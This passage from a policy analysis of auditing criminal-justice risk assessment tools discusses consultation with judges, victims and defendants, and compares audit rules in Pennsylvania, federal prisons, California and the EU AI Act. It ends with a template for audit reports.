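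Lawyers may also have wanted little help with the task the software addressed. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), 14 people who work in public defense saw AI as most useful for going through large amounts of digital evidence and least suited to courtroom representation and defense strategy.

The lawyers' stated interest was a very poor predictor of use, so asking judges whether they would use a new tool could also mislead an auditor.

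### Questions to ask before deployment

It is safer to ask people what they already do and check their answers against records. Pruss asked judges to talk through a case from the past week, and an auditor can do the same before a tool is in use. The auditor can also print the proposed flag on forms from closed cases and ask judges what they would do next.

| Question | Problem it could reveal | How to check the answer |
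|---|---|---|
| **For judges:** When did you last order a presentence report, and when did you last decide against one? | Settled habits that a flag won't change | Each judge's past ordering rate |
| When did a report last change the sentence you had in mind? | Reports that tell judges little new | A sample of local reports |
| What does this form tell you about the defendant, and what does it ask you to do? | A flag that judges can't find or interpret | The share of judges who answer correctly |
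| How did you learn about the last change to the guidelines? | Training that doesn't reach judges | Attendance records and a short quiz |
| What would you most like to know before you pass sentence? | A tool that answers a different question | The information the tool actually provides |
| Which other risk tools do you use, and what do you think of them? | Distrust of algorithms in general | Past decisions in cases with those scores |
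| What would you do if the score contradicted your own view? | A habit of explaining scores away | Practice cases, with the score shown first to half the judges |
| Where could you send a defendant instead of jail? | A shortage of programs | Places available and waiting times |
| **For probation officers:** How many more reports could your office write each month? | Unfunded work | Staffing and current caseloads |
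| How long does a report take, and where does the defendant wait? | Longer detention | Dates in court and jail records |

A few interviews can be enough to reject an assumption of full uptake. If an auditor picks 15 judges at random and none of them would order a report because of a flag, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in five judges statewide would. Given how the public defenders behaved, judges who say a flag would make no difference are more believable than judges who promise to follow it. At 50 minutes each, 15 interviews take less than 13 hours, and the students who reviewed Pennsylvania's tool in 2019 had about five months.

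Getting randomly chosen judges to take part is harder. Only 17% of those Pruss approached agreed, whereas 53% replied to the Virginia survey, which was shorter and anonymous and came with a letter from the chief justice. A judge chaired Pennsylvania's Commission in 2019, so the Commission was well placed to ask other judges to cooperate.

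## Consulting the people who use the tool and the people it scores

Judges and probation officers can say how a tool would fit into their work, but they see only part of a case. A defendant's family knows whether he would lose his job or home during a 60-day wait for a presentence report. Defense lawyers know whether they learn of a flag in time to respond, and prosecutors know how many flagged cases they have already settled by plea agreement. A victim may know of unreported crimes, which are missing from the tool's data.

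An auditor can check the facts reported by the people who use the tool and the people it scores, but not their opinions about what the tool should do. Consultation methods differ in how much of each they yield.

| Method | What it yields | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearings | Objections to a published proposal, from anyone who comes | Organized groups dominate, and there is little time for follow-up questions |
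| Interviews | Detailed accounts of particular cases | They take time, and people choose whether to take part |
| Paid community advisers | Better questions, before the research begins | Fees are small, but two or three people can't represent everyone |
| A say over the audit's questions | Tests of what stakeholders most want to know | The agency and the auditor give up some control |

### Women who answered a police questionnaire

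Spain's VioGén system scores the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports violence, a police officer questions her and marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The score affects how much police protection she gets. For *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, interviewed 31 women who had gone through this process. Eticas found the women through a foundation with a network of more than 27,000 survivors of domestic violence. Seven lawyers also answered a survey.

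More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Women often answer it soon after an attack, and some said they struggled to recall events or organize their thoughts. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to the hospital. About a third never learned their score, and one woman thought the score set the distance for a restraining order. A migrant woman said police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. If she had given up after the first refusal, no validation study would have included her.

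Auditors would not have found these problems from scores and outcomes alone. Wrong answers make a tool less accurate, but the data don't show that a woman gave them because she was in shock.

Eticas nevertheless claims more than its interviews can support. It concedes that the sample is not representative, but it also says the problems lead to "poor or biased inputs in 80% of the cases". A woman can find a questionnaire confusing and still answer it correctly. To measure the effect, police could repeat the questionnaire a few days later with a random sample of women and see how many scores change.

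The statistical part of the audit is weaker. The Interior Ministry never gave Eticas the data it requested, and Martinez, Garcia and colleagues also complain that researchers outside the ministry have too little information to study VioGén. Eticas instead used public records of 126 women whose partners or former partners killed them after they had reported violence. Of these women, 55 had received a protection order. Eticas counted the other 71 as cases the system had missed, although it acknowledged that the records also reflect judges' decisions.

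An audit that counts only deaths makes a system that saves lives look worse than it is. Suppose 200 women would be killed without protection, and the system identifies 150 of them. If protection saves 100 of the 150, the other 50 die, as do the 50 women the system missed. An auditor looking only at deaths would conclude that the system had identified half of the women at risk, when it had identified three-quarters.

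Eticas also reported that women without children were "systematically assigned a lesser risk score". It based this on protection orders, which 48 of 100 mothers and 6 of 21 women without children had received. The difference of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Two audits of a prison tool

Two outside audits of RisCanvi, which rates the risks posed by inmates in Catalan prisons, appeared in 2024 and reached very different conclusions. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) tests five kinds of risk, including violent reoffending and self-harm. Dribia had access to the justice ministry's data from 2015 to 2020. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality,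 although the tool underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. The other auditor, Eticas, interviewed inmates, lawyers and psychologists, compared the tool's workings with public data on 3,600 people released in 2015, and concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable.

Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led RisCanvi's development, replied that the tool had changed substantially since 2015. This is a good answer to Eticas' statistics but not to its interviews. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that inmates lacked awareness of the system and their own risk level, and that the professionals who used it often didn't fully understand it. An inmate who doesn't know he has a score can't point out that it is based on a mistake in his file. Dribia could not have learned about these gaps in understanding from the ministry's data, although Eticas needed more than interviews to learn whether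 the tool was equally accurate for Spanish and foreign inmates.

Eticas also criticized the lack of human intervention, because staff changed fewer than 5% of RisCanvi's results. That figure is ambiguous because staff may agree with the scores they leave unchanged. Interviewers could ask them why they kept the score in some recent cases.

One team can combine interviews with a technical review. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, studied the PSA pretrial tool as San Francisco used it. They interviewed a deputy public defender, a computer scientist, a policy director at the ACLU of California and two people with past convictions. The public defender gave them a sample of the report the court receives.

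The two people with convictions also sorted cards. They first named the information they thought would best predict whether a defendant would come to court or reoffend. They saw the cards, which listed the PSA's factors and others in use elsewhere, only after answering, so the tool's list could not influence their first answers. Two people are too few to show what defendants in general think, but they can suggest a factor the developers overlooked. If courts record that factor, an auditor can add it to the model and test whether the predictions improve.

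Faddoul and colleagues then proposed a different design that reports each prediction's error rate and leaves the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. Interviewers could also ask judges whether they would find this useful.

### Advisers who changed the questions

Interviewers may never hear about a problem if they don't think to ask about it. Before Pruss interviewed Pennsylvania's judges, she hired two advisers from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, a community organization. One had been in prison, and the other worked with prisoners and their families. She met with them to decide what the study should cover, then asked them to comment on a draft of her interview guide. She paid them $40 an hour, so 20 hours' work from each would have cost $1,600.

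One adviser feared that the tool would make judges more likely to ignore the humanity and circumstances of the people they sentenced. Both advisers wanted judges to talk about the personal side of their decisions. Pruss added questions about judges' concerns and the personal factors they considered. The concern judges raised most often was the loss of humanity. The new questions were fairly neutral, though they could have encouraged that answer. The guide has a question about whether judges had "any concerns about the tool's introduction" and doesn't mention humanity.

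Pruss acknowledges that differences in race and social position probably affected what her advisers felt comfortable telling her. Their organization had also testified against the tool. An auditor who wanted a wider range of questions could also hire a crime victim and a probation officer for a similar fee.

Stakeholders had already influenced the Carnegie Mellon students' review, but only indirectly, when objections at the hearings led the Commission's staff to add a question about gender. In November 2018 the AI Now Institute urged the Commission to concentrate on reducing racial disparities and the prison population. Staff wrote the students' brief the next month, but the tasks the Commission later listed did not include estimating the tool's effect on either. If critics could have added one question to the brief, the students might have had to examine what judges would do with the flags.

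### What the Pennsylvania hearings changed

The Commission acted on some of the objections in the testimony it received between 2017 and 2019.

| Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Arrests are a poor measure of reoffending | The Commission now counts only arrests that lead to a conviction |
| Risk labels will prejudice judges | Judges no longer see scores or labels |
| Flagged defendants will face a second, possibly biased assessment by probation staff | The form now asks only for "additional information" |
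| Probation offices can't afford the extra work | They received no extra resources |
| Prior convictions reflect biased policing | Prior convictions still count |
| The state should not use risk assessment at sentencing | The Commission adopted the tool |

The second assessment was a serious concern. Nearly every county probation office already used a risk and needs assessment, but the tools differed. WITF reported that one of the more common ones considers a person's education, job, finances and neighborhood. Philadelphia's reportedly used zip codes, which can stand in for race.

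The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing mostly accepted changes that didn't require it to give anything up. It couldn't repeal the legislature's mandate or give probation offices money, but it could have postponed the tool until money was available. In July 2019 it asked the public whether it should do so, and AI Now said it should. The Commission instead stopped recommending a specific report, and courts began using the tool without the funding.

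Witnesses did not have equal opportunities to influence these decisions. State law lists eleven groups that must have a chance to testify, including prosecutors, police chiefs, prison wardens, public defenders and law professors. None specifically represents victims, former prisoners or defendants' families, though anyone may testify. The August 2019 hearings took place on weekdays during working hours, and the Commission asked witnesses to register five business days ahead. Only one person, a county's chief public defender, testified in Harrisburg. But the ACLU of Pennsylvania counted dozens of "impacted community members" among the witnesses over the whole campaign.

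### When critics win and judges lose interest

Removing the labels is the hardest case for the view that consultation improves a tool. Critics persuaded the Commission to hide the scores, and judges then found little use for what remained. Some judges had wanted the full assessment of risk and needs that the Commission stopped recommending after critics objected. A probation officer told Pruss that the Commission was "trying to make certain groups happy".

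Opponents considered the result a success. The ACLU of Pennsylvania told its members that the commissioners had "heard you". Hannah Sassaman, an organizer in Philadelphia, told Technical.ly, a technology news site, that the adopted version would be "considerably less damaging". If the tool was likely to lengthen sentences, opponents were right to want judges to see less of it. By the legislature's standard, the change failed, because a flag that judges ignore doesn't help them find people to divert from prison.

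Sassaman also expected the new version to involve "real investigation into the humanity of the person at sentencing". That required judges to order reports, but almost none of the judges Pruss interviewed ordered them because of a flag, so the critics didn't get this part of what they thought they had won either.

There is limited evidence that the critics were to blame for the tool's failure. Nobody knows whether judges would have diverted more people if they had seen the labels. Labels would not have made presentence reports more useful to the judges who already found them unhelpful, and they could have led some judges to sentence high-risk defendants more harshly. It may have been reasonable for the Commission to give up an uncertain benefit to avoid that possible harm.

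The Commission also adopted only half of the state bar association's proposal, which it credited for the change. The association had suggested hiding the scores and, at the same time, changing a court rule so that probation offices could prepare reports without waiting for a judge to ask. Under that plan, judges would have received the report even if they ignored the form. The Commission hid the scores but left the decision to order a report with the judge. It could not have changed the court rule alone, and the plan would have needed money for thousands of additional reports. But the two parts of the plan depended on each other, and the part the Commission adopted made the flag less informative.

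At the August hearings, witnesses commented on a notation that recommended a particular report. The Commission changed the wording after the hearings and voted two weeks after the last one, so witnesses never got to comment at a hearing on the notation that judges now see. When an agency changes a tool to satisfy one group, it should show the new version to the others before adopting it.

Some compromises might have partly satisfied both sides, such as a form that identified only low-risk defendants, so that high-risk ones looked the same as the typical majority. Some critics would still have objected, since defendants without the low-risk label might have suffered by comparison. A hearing is a poor place to work out a compromise, because witnesses speak one after another about a single proposal. An auditor could instead bring a few judges, defenders and former defendants together to compare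 several versions of the form.

### Disagreement about whether the tool should exist

Dean Beer, the public defender who testified alone in Harrisburg, wanted the legislature to withdraw its order to create a tool. LegiScan's *PA SB474* (2019) records that in March seven Democrats had introduced a bill to do this, which died after going to the Judiciary Committee. Representative Todd Stephens, the Commission's vice-chair, disagreed with Beer and told the Harrisburg hearing that it was immoral to send someone to state prison based on the crime and prior record alone, without asking what was driving the person's behavior.

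An auditor has no authority to decide whether the tool should exist, but one who treats its existence as settled has taken a side and will probably overlook evidence that matters to the other. The fairest approach is to include "no tool" among the options and test it like the others. AI Now's claim that the tool would not reduce imprisonment is a prediction about sentences, which the Commission could have tested in a trial. The belief that courts should not sentence people using statistics about others is a moral one, and the auditor should report it as such, not as an error that better data would correct.

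The two sides also agreed on more than the hearings suggested. According to WITF, the ACLU and other advocates would have preferred an in-depth personal assessment of everyone facing sentencing. Stephens said the state lacked the means and saw the tool as the next best option. A probation officer who spoke to Pruss also hoped that every defendant would one day be assessed. So part of the dispute was about money. The tool flags about 22% of cases, so assessing everyone would take about four and a half times as many reports. An auditor could have estimated the cost of both plans, which would have been more useful to the legislature than more testimony.

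In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that every important audit should identify who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without the system. They cite the program that predicted patients' medical costs instead of their needs. Predicting something closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that doesn't question the objective can miss an error of that size.

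Pennsylvania's legislature chose the objective in 2010, years before most of the testimony, so witnesses could change the tool's design but not its purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. This would have exposed the real disagreement much earlier but not ended it, because victims and defendants are both affected and may want different things. An elected legislature has a better claim to choose the objective than an auditor or a panel of advisers, but it should hear from victims and defendants first.

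Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in Hendrix's interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026) that an algorithm should be judged by what it does in practice. He helped build a system for Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. It soon stopped working because the city lacked the staff to maintain it, and the city couldn't afford the repairs and demolitions anyway. A few early conversations with city officials might have revealed both problems.

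Green's test applies to consultation too. The Pennsylvania critics influenced the design, but the number of changes they won doesn't show how much they helped defendants. That depends on the sentences defendants would have received under the earlier version, which no court ever used.

### Whose voices, and at what price

People who take part in consultations are rarely typical. Eticas found its interviewees through a survivors' network, and the ACLU of Pennsylvania organized more than a thousand of its members to oppose the tool. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to learn. If one woman says that police turned her away, the auditor can look for other cases whether or not she is typical. But if the auditor wants to know how many false alarms people would accept to prevent one violent crime, campaigners are a bad guide. A survey of randomly chosen residents would be better,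 with extra interviews in the neighborhoods where courts sentence the most people.

Consultation also takes time. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing (2018) expected in April of that year to adopt the tool in June, but did not do so until September 2019. Stephens complained of "relitigating the same issues". However, nearly five years had passed between the legislature's order and the first published proposal, so the hearings caused only part of the delay. The law requires hearings within 60 days of each proposal, which is not long. The Commission spent most of the time on repeated redesigns, and might have needed fewer if it had shown rough versions to judges and critics before publishing its first proposal.

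Agencies can also consult people without intending to change much. The US Justice Department held listening sessions in April 2019, three months before it published PATTERN, its risk tool for federal prisons. The National Institute of Justice's *First Step Act Listening Sessions 1 and 2* records a warning from a reform group, #cut50, that risk tools could amplify racial disparities. The department later found in its own reviews that PATTERN overpredicted reoffending by Black prisoners.

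The National Institute of Justice held two more sessions in September 2022. It lists 15 participants, all academics, researchers, lawyers or advocates. None is described as a former prisoner, a relative of a prisoner, a victim or a prison officer. Participants suggested counting only convictions as recidivism, giving old offenses less weight and adding more factors that prisoners can change. The Institute promised to "consider the feasibility" of these changes, but said it was already pursuing new models based on advice from eight experts, mostly professors, whom it had consulted separately.

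That difference may be justified, because the Institute could immediately try the statistical methods the experts proposed but didn't yet have the data to count convictions. But participants can't tell a practical obstacle from a polite refusal unless the agency answers each suggestion. In July 2019, Pennsylvania's Commission answered each suggestion from the Carnegie Mellon students and the bar association with its decision and reasons. It posted the hearing witnesses' testimony online but didn't answer them individually.

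Auditors who work closely with stakeholders may come to share their aims. Eticas relied on a survivors' foundation to find the women it interviewed, and Pruss's advisers belonged to a group that opposed the tool. Auditors who work for the agency face the same risk. Eticas points out that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop it or who have ties to the ministry or the police. An auditor can limit both kinds of influence by choosing the outcome, error measures and statistical tests before seeing any results, and by publishing that plan. Stakeholders can then add questions, but neither they nor the agency can drop a test because they dislike the result.

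## What the rules require and what an audit report should state

Publishing a plan in advance stops an auditor from dropping a test, but only if the plan includes that test. A law can make sure it does by requiring certain measurements. The rules for Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, for federal prisons, for pretrial release in California and for AI systems in the European Union all require someone to check a tool's predictions. They differ much more on whether anyone must check how people use those predictions.

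### What Pennsylvania's courts have to record

The Pennsylvania Code required the Commission on Sentencing to analyze the tool's impact after its first year, analyze the source of the additional information that courts received, and publish information on sentencing patterns and racial impact. These duties covered much more than accuracy, but they applied only once. The first year fell during the pandemic, so it was a poor guide to later years.

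Judges also have to supply evidence of use. When the form recommends additional information, the Pennsylvania Code requires the court to record on the form whether it received and considered any before sentencing. The form then goes electronically to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which should therefore receive nearly 10,000 of these answers a year. The Commission takes requests for its data sets, so an outside auditor could ask for them.

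The answers alone would not measure uptake. A judge who orders a report after every trial can truthfully answer yes without noticing a flag. The rule also doesn't cover typical-risk cases, so an auditor would have nothing to compare the flagged cases with. If courts had to answer in every case, an auditor could compare defendants just inside and just outside a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. If, for example, courts received reports for 32% of defendants just inside the cut-off and 31% of those just outside, the flag probably made little difference.

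The Commission must also revalidate the tool every three years, and its list of reports includes a *Revalidation of Pennsylvania's Sentencing Risk Assessment Instrument*. The section of the Code that requires revalidation doesn't specify an accuracy measure, which groups to compare or how old the data can be. Courts started using the tool in July 2020, so almost nobody sentenced with it could have completed the three-year follow-up by July 2023. To meet a 2023 deadline, an auditor would have had to study people sentenced before courts used the tool or shorten the follow-up.

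### Three tests a year for the federal prison tool

The First Step Act's annual review of PATTERN covers predictive accuracy, racial and ethnic neutrality, and dynamic validity, which concerns whether prisoners can change their scores while in custody. Dynamic validity matters because the Act rewards prisoners for completing programs, and they could not improve a score based only on past crimes.

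The National Institute of Justice tested this on people released in the year to September 2019. On the general scale for men, the average score fell from 43.0 at the first assessment to 36.6 at the last, and the share of men in the minimum or low category rose from 42% to 52%. People who moved to a lower category had the lowest recidivism rates, and people who moved to a higher one had the highest. So changes in the score are informative about risk. PATTERN's rewards can't have caused these changes, because these people left prison before the tool came into use.

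None of the three tests covers how the tool is used. This matters less than it would for a sentencing tool, because a rule links the extra credit to the risk category and no judge has to act on the score. A reviewer could still check whether eligible prisoners received their credit, and whether the prospect of earning it led more prisoners to join programs.

The review doesn't have to assess consultation either, though the Justice Department does consult people. The department postponed correcting PATTERN's faulty weights until it could discuss the research plan with an independent review committee and other stakeholders. When consultation delays correcting a known error, the agency should at least set a date for the consultation to end.

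### California counts disagreements

California requires a direct measure of how judges respond to a tool. The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) added section 1320.35, which covers pretrial release tools, to the state's Penal Code. An agency must validate its tool at least every three years, using its own most recent data or, if it has none, recent data from a similar part of the state. Records as old as Pennsylvania's would be hard to defend under that rule. The agency must also publish its validation studies and the weight given to each item in the score.

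The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, must publish each tool's accuracy by gender, race or ethnicity, and offense type in a yearly report. It must also report the proportion of cases in which the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation.

The law limits these duties to places with enough funding. When California Courts' *SB 36* (2024) appeared, the state had 58 counties, but only the 17 courts in a $75 million pilot program had the infrastructure to take part. Four of the 17 had stopped sending case-level data, and Los Angeles had paused. The law also requires results by ZIP code, but about 66% of cases had no ZIP code on file. The report's section on judges' disagreements with recommendations draws on 180,693 assessments from 12 counties. In some other places, probation staff pass on the score without a recommendation, so judges have none to reject.

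Even complete figures would show only how often judges depart from the tool's recommendations, not how much the tool influences them, because judges often make the recommended decision without having seen the recommendation, as in Dane County. To estimate the tool's effect, the Judicial Council would need data on similar cases decided without the tool, which the law doesn't require.

The California Courts report calculates outcome rates only for groups of at least 30 people, which is a low minimum. If half of a group of 30 missed court, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

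The legislature also asked for recommendations by July 2022 on how to reduce bias in pretrial decisions. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) was published six months late. It made four general recommendations and left each pilot county to develop its own strategy based on its budget and validation results.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that American rules on risk tools often cover group fairness and which facts a tool may use, but neglect individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes. Group averages can hide violations of that principle. Differences between judges as large as Virginia's could exist even if the statewide averages for Black and white defendants were identical. An auditor can look for such differences by comparing outcomes for people with the same score who came before different judges.

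### European duties that have not started

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide, lists law enforcement and the administration of justice among the areas where such systems occur. These systems include tools that law enforcement bodies use to assess a person's risk of reoffending, as long as the assessment isn't based solely on profiling. The European Commission also gives domestic violence risk tools as an example, which seems to cover Spain's VioGén. Agencies may still dispute whether a points scale that can be scored by hand is an AI system.

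These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets December 2, 2027 as the starting date for high-risk systems in these areas. Tools already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, such as prison services, must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

Once the duties apply, developers will have to meet accuracy requirements and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, adds that developers must keep a plan for monitoring their systems after release. Public bodies will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and describe how they intend to use it, whom it might harm and how staff will oversee it.

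This requirement makes an agency consider use in advance, but a description of intended use isn't evidence of actual use. Pennsylvania's Commission could have completed such an assessment in 2019 by writing that judges would see the flag and order a report. The Act encourages agencies to involve affected groups in the assessment but doesn't require it.

The European Union's 2026 amendments could help auditors who study how tools are used. They allow agencies that use high-risk systems, as well as developers, to process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One reason the European Union gives is that the agency using a system can introduce bias through its own actions. The overrides by Pennsylvania's juvenile detention staff are an example.

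| Rules | Predictions | Evidence of use | Effects on decisions | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Revalidation every three years | Courts record whether they received and considered information | Sentencing patterns and racial impact, once | Hearings on proposals, but none for audits |
| First Step Act's annual review | Accuracy, racial neutrality and change over time | Not required | Not required | Not required |
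| California | Accuracy and bias, at least every three years | Yearly rate of disagreement with the tool | Release rates, without a comparison group | Not required |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Accuracy and bias | Description of intended use | Possible harm to rights, assessed in advance | Encouraged |

A law can also require an agency to measure a tool's performance without requiring it to act on the result. California's law defines "validate" as using accepted methods to measure a tool's accuracy and any bias, so an agency could validate a tool whose AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Pennsylvania's revalidation rule likewise sets no consequence for a bad result. The First Step Act, by contrast, requires the Justice Department to reduce the disparities it finds.

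### The Partnership on AI's ten requirements

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, published a broader standard in 2019, after California passed a bill to require risk tools in pretrial detention decisions. Its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* sets ten requirements, in three groups, for using such tools responsibly.

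| Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Validity, accuracy and bias | Use data that measure the intended outcome; measure and reduce bias; keep different predictions separate |
| The people who use the tool | Make predictions easy to interpret; report their uncertainty; train users |
| Governance | Fit the tool to public policy goals; open it to outside review; keep records so that people can challenge a score; monitor and audit the tool after deployment |

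The second group covers problems that a purely statistical audit would miss. But training is weak evidence that people understand a tool, as the Douglas County caseworkers' mistakes about their scores showed. None of the ten requirements specifically calls for measuring uptake, though an audit after deployment could measure it.

The Partnership on AI also lists four standards for judging a tool: perfect fairness, the fairest result the data allow, current practice, and other reforms with the same aim. Its contributors widely preferred comparison with other reforms. In Pennsylvania, that would have meant comparing the flag with the state bar association's plan to let probation offices prepare reports without waiting for a judge's order. The Partnership accepts current practice as the standard where a legislature has left an agency no choice, and the Commission was in that position.

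An overwhelming majority of the experts consulted thought the tools were not ready to help decide whom to detain without an individual hearing. This is good evidence of what they believed, but it doesn't measure what the tools do in court. Ragnedda and Ruiu extend the governance requirements in their 2026 proposal by asking who chose the system's objective.

### A reporting template

An audit report can separate what it has established from what it has assumed by giving a result for each of six claims.

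| Claim | Evidence needed | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks people correctly | An AUC and its margin of error for each predicted outcome, from people outside the development data | A single accuracy percentage |
| Its probabilities are right here and now | Predicted and observed rates at each score, from recent local cases | A good AUC, or a test on the data that supplied the probabilities |
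| Its errors fall evenly | Reoffending rates by score and error rates at the cut-offs in use, for each group, under several assumptions about policing | One fairness measure |
| Decision-makers will use it | Before launch, interviews checked against records, and practice cases; afterwards, similar decisions with and without the tool | Training attendance, promises to use it, or rates of agreement |
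| It will change outcomes | A randomized trial or a comparison with similar cases, covering sentences, detention, reoffending and gaps between groups | A projection that assumes full uptake |
| Those affected had a say | A list of who took part, what they asked for, and the agency's answer to each request | The number of hearings |

The Bureau of Justice Assistance suggests that agencies ask about ranking, calibration, errors and subgroups before adopting a tool. These questions cover the first three claims. An auditor can't infer the other three from the answers, because judges may ignore an accurate tool or follow an uninformative one.

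Each entry should give the place, the period, the number of people studied and the number whose outcomes are missing. It should then report one of four results: supported, contradicted, inconclusive or not tested. An inconclusive result should include a range, like the one for new crime in the Dane County trial.

For an untested claim, the report should explain why nobody tested it, what its recommendations assume instead, and how they would change if the assumption were wrong. The Carnegie Mellon students might have written this about use in 2019:

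> Our projection assumes that judges order a report in every flagged case. We have not tested this assumption because no court has used the tool. If judges rarely order one, the differences between counties will remain, and our advice about high-risk predictions will affect few defendants.

This statement belongs in the summary, beside the accuracy figures, because many officials will read nothing else. An untested claim need not stop courts from adopting a tool, since nobody can fully measure its effects before courts use it. But it is a good reason to test the tool first in a randomly chosen half of cases.

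### When to revise a tool and when to withdraw it

Before testing begins, the agency and the auditor should agree on which results would require a change. Otherwise the agency can explain away a bad result.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The ranking is little better than chance, and the sample is large enough to rule out a useful AUC | Withdraw the scale |
| The ranking is sound but the probabilities are wrong | Correct the published rates and reconsider the cut-offs |
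| The same score means different risks for different groups | Revise the outcome, the factors or the weights |
| Few people act on the tool | Find and fix the cause, measure again, and withdraw the tool if use stays low |
| The tool increases detention or widens a racial gap without a benefit that justifies it | Suspend the tool at once |
| A trial rules out any worthwhile benefit | Withdraw the tool |
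| Affected people report a problem that nobody has tested | Test it before renewing the tool |

The agency still has to decide what counts as low use or a worthwhile benefit. Pennsylvania's Commission could have announced in 2020 that it would reconsider the tool if, after two years, flags were leading to reports in fewer than 5% of the cases that didn't already have one. Another agency might choose 2% or 20%, but any published threshold would have made the later finding harder to ignore.

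An agency should have time to fix an unused tool before withdrawing it, but should not keep it indefinitely. A flag that nobody follows does little harm, and a clearer form might make it useful. However, the agency must still train staff and revalidate the tool, and its existence may lead legislators to think they have already dealt with the problem it was meant to solve.

If the law requires an agency to have a tool, as in Pennsylvania, an auditor who finds that no version is worth keeping should report that to the legislature.
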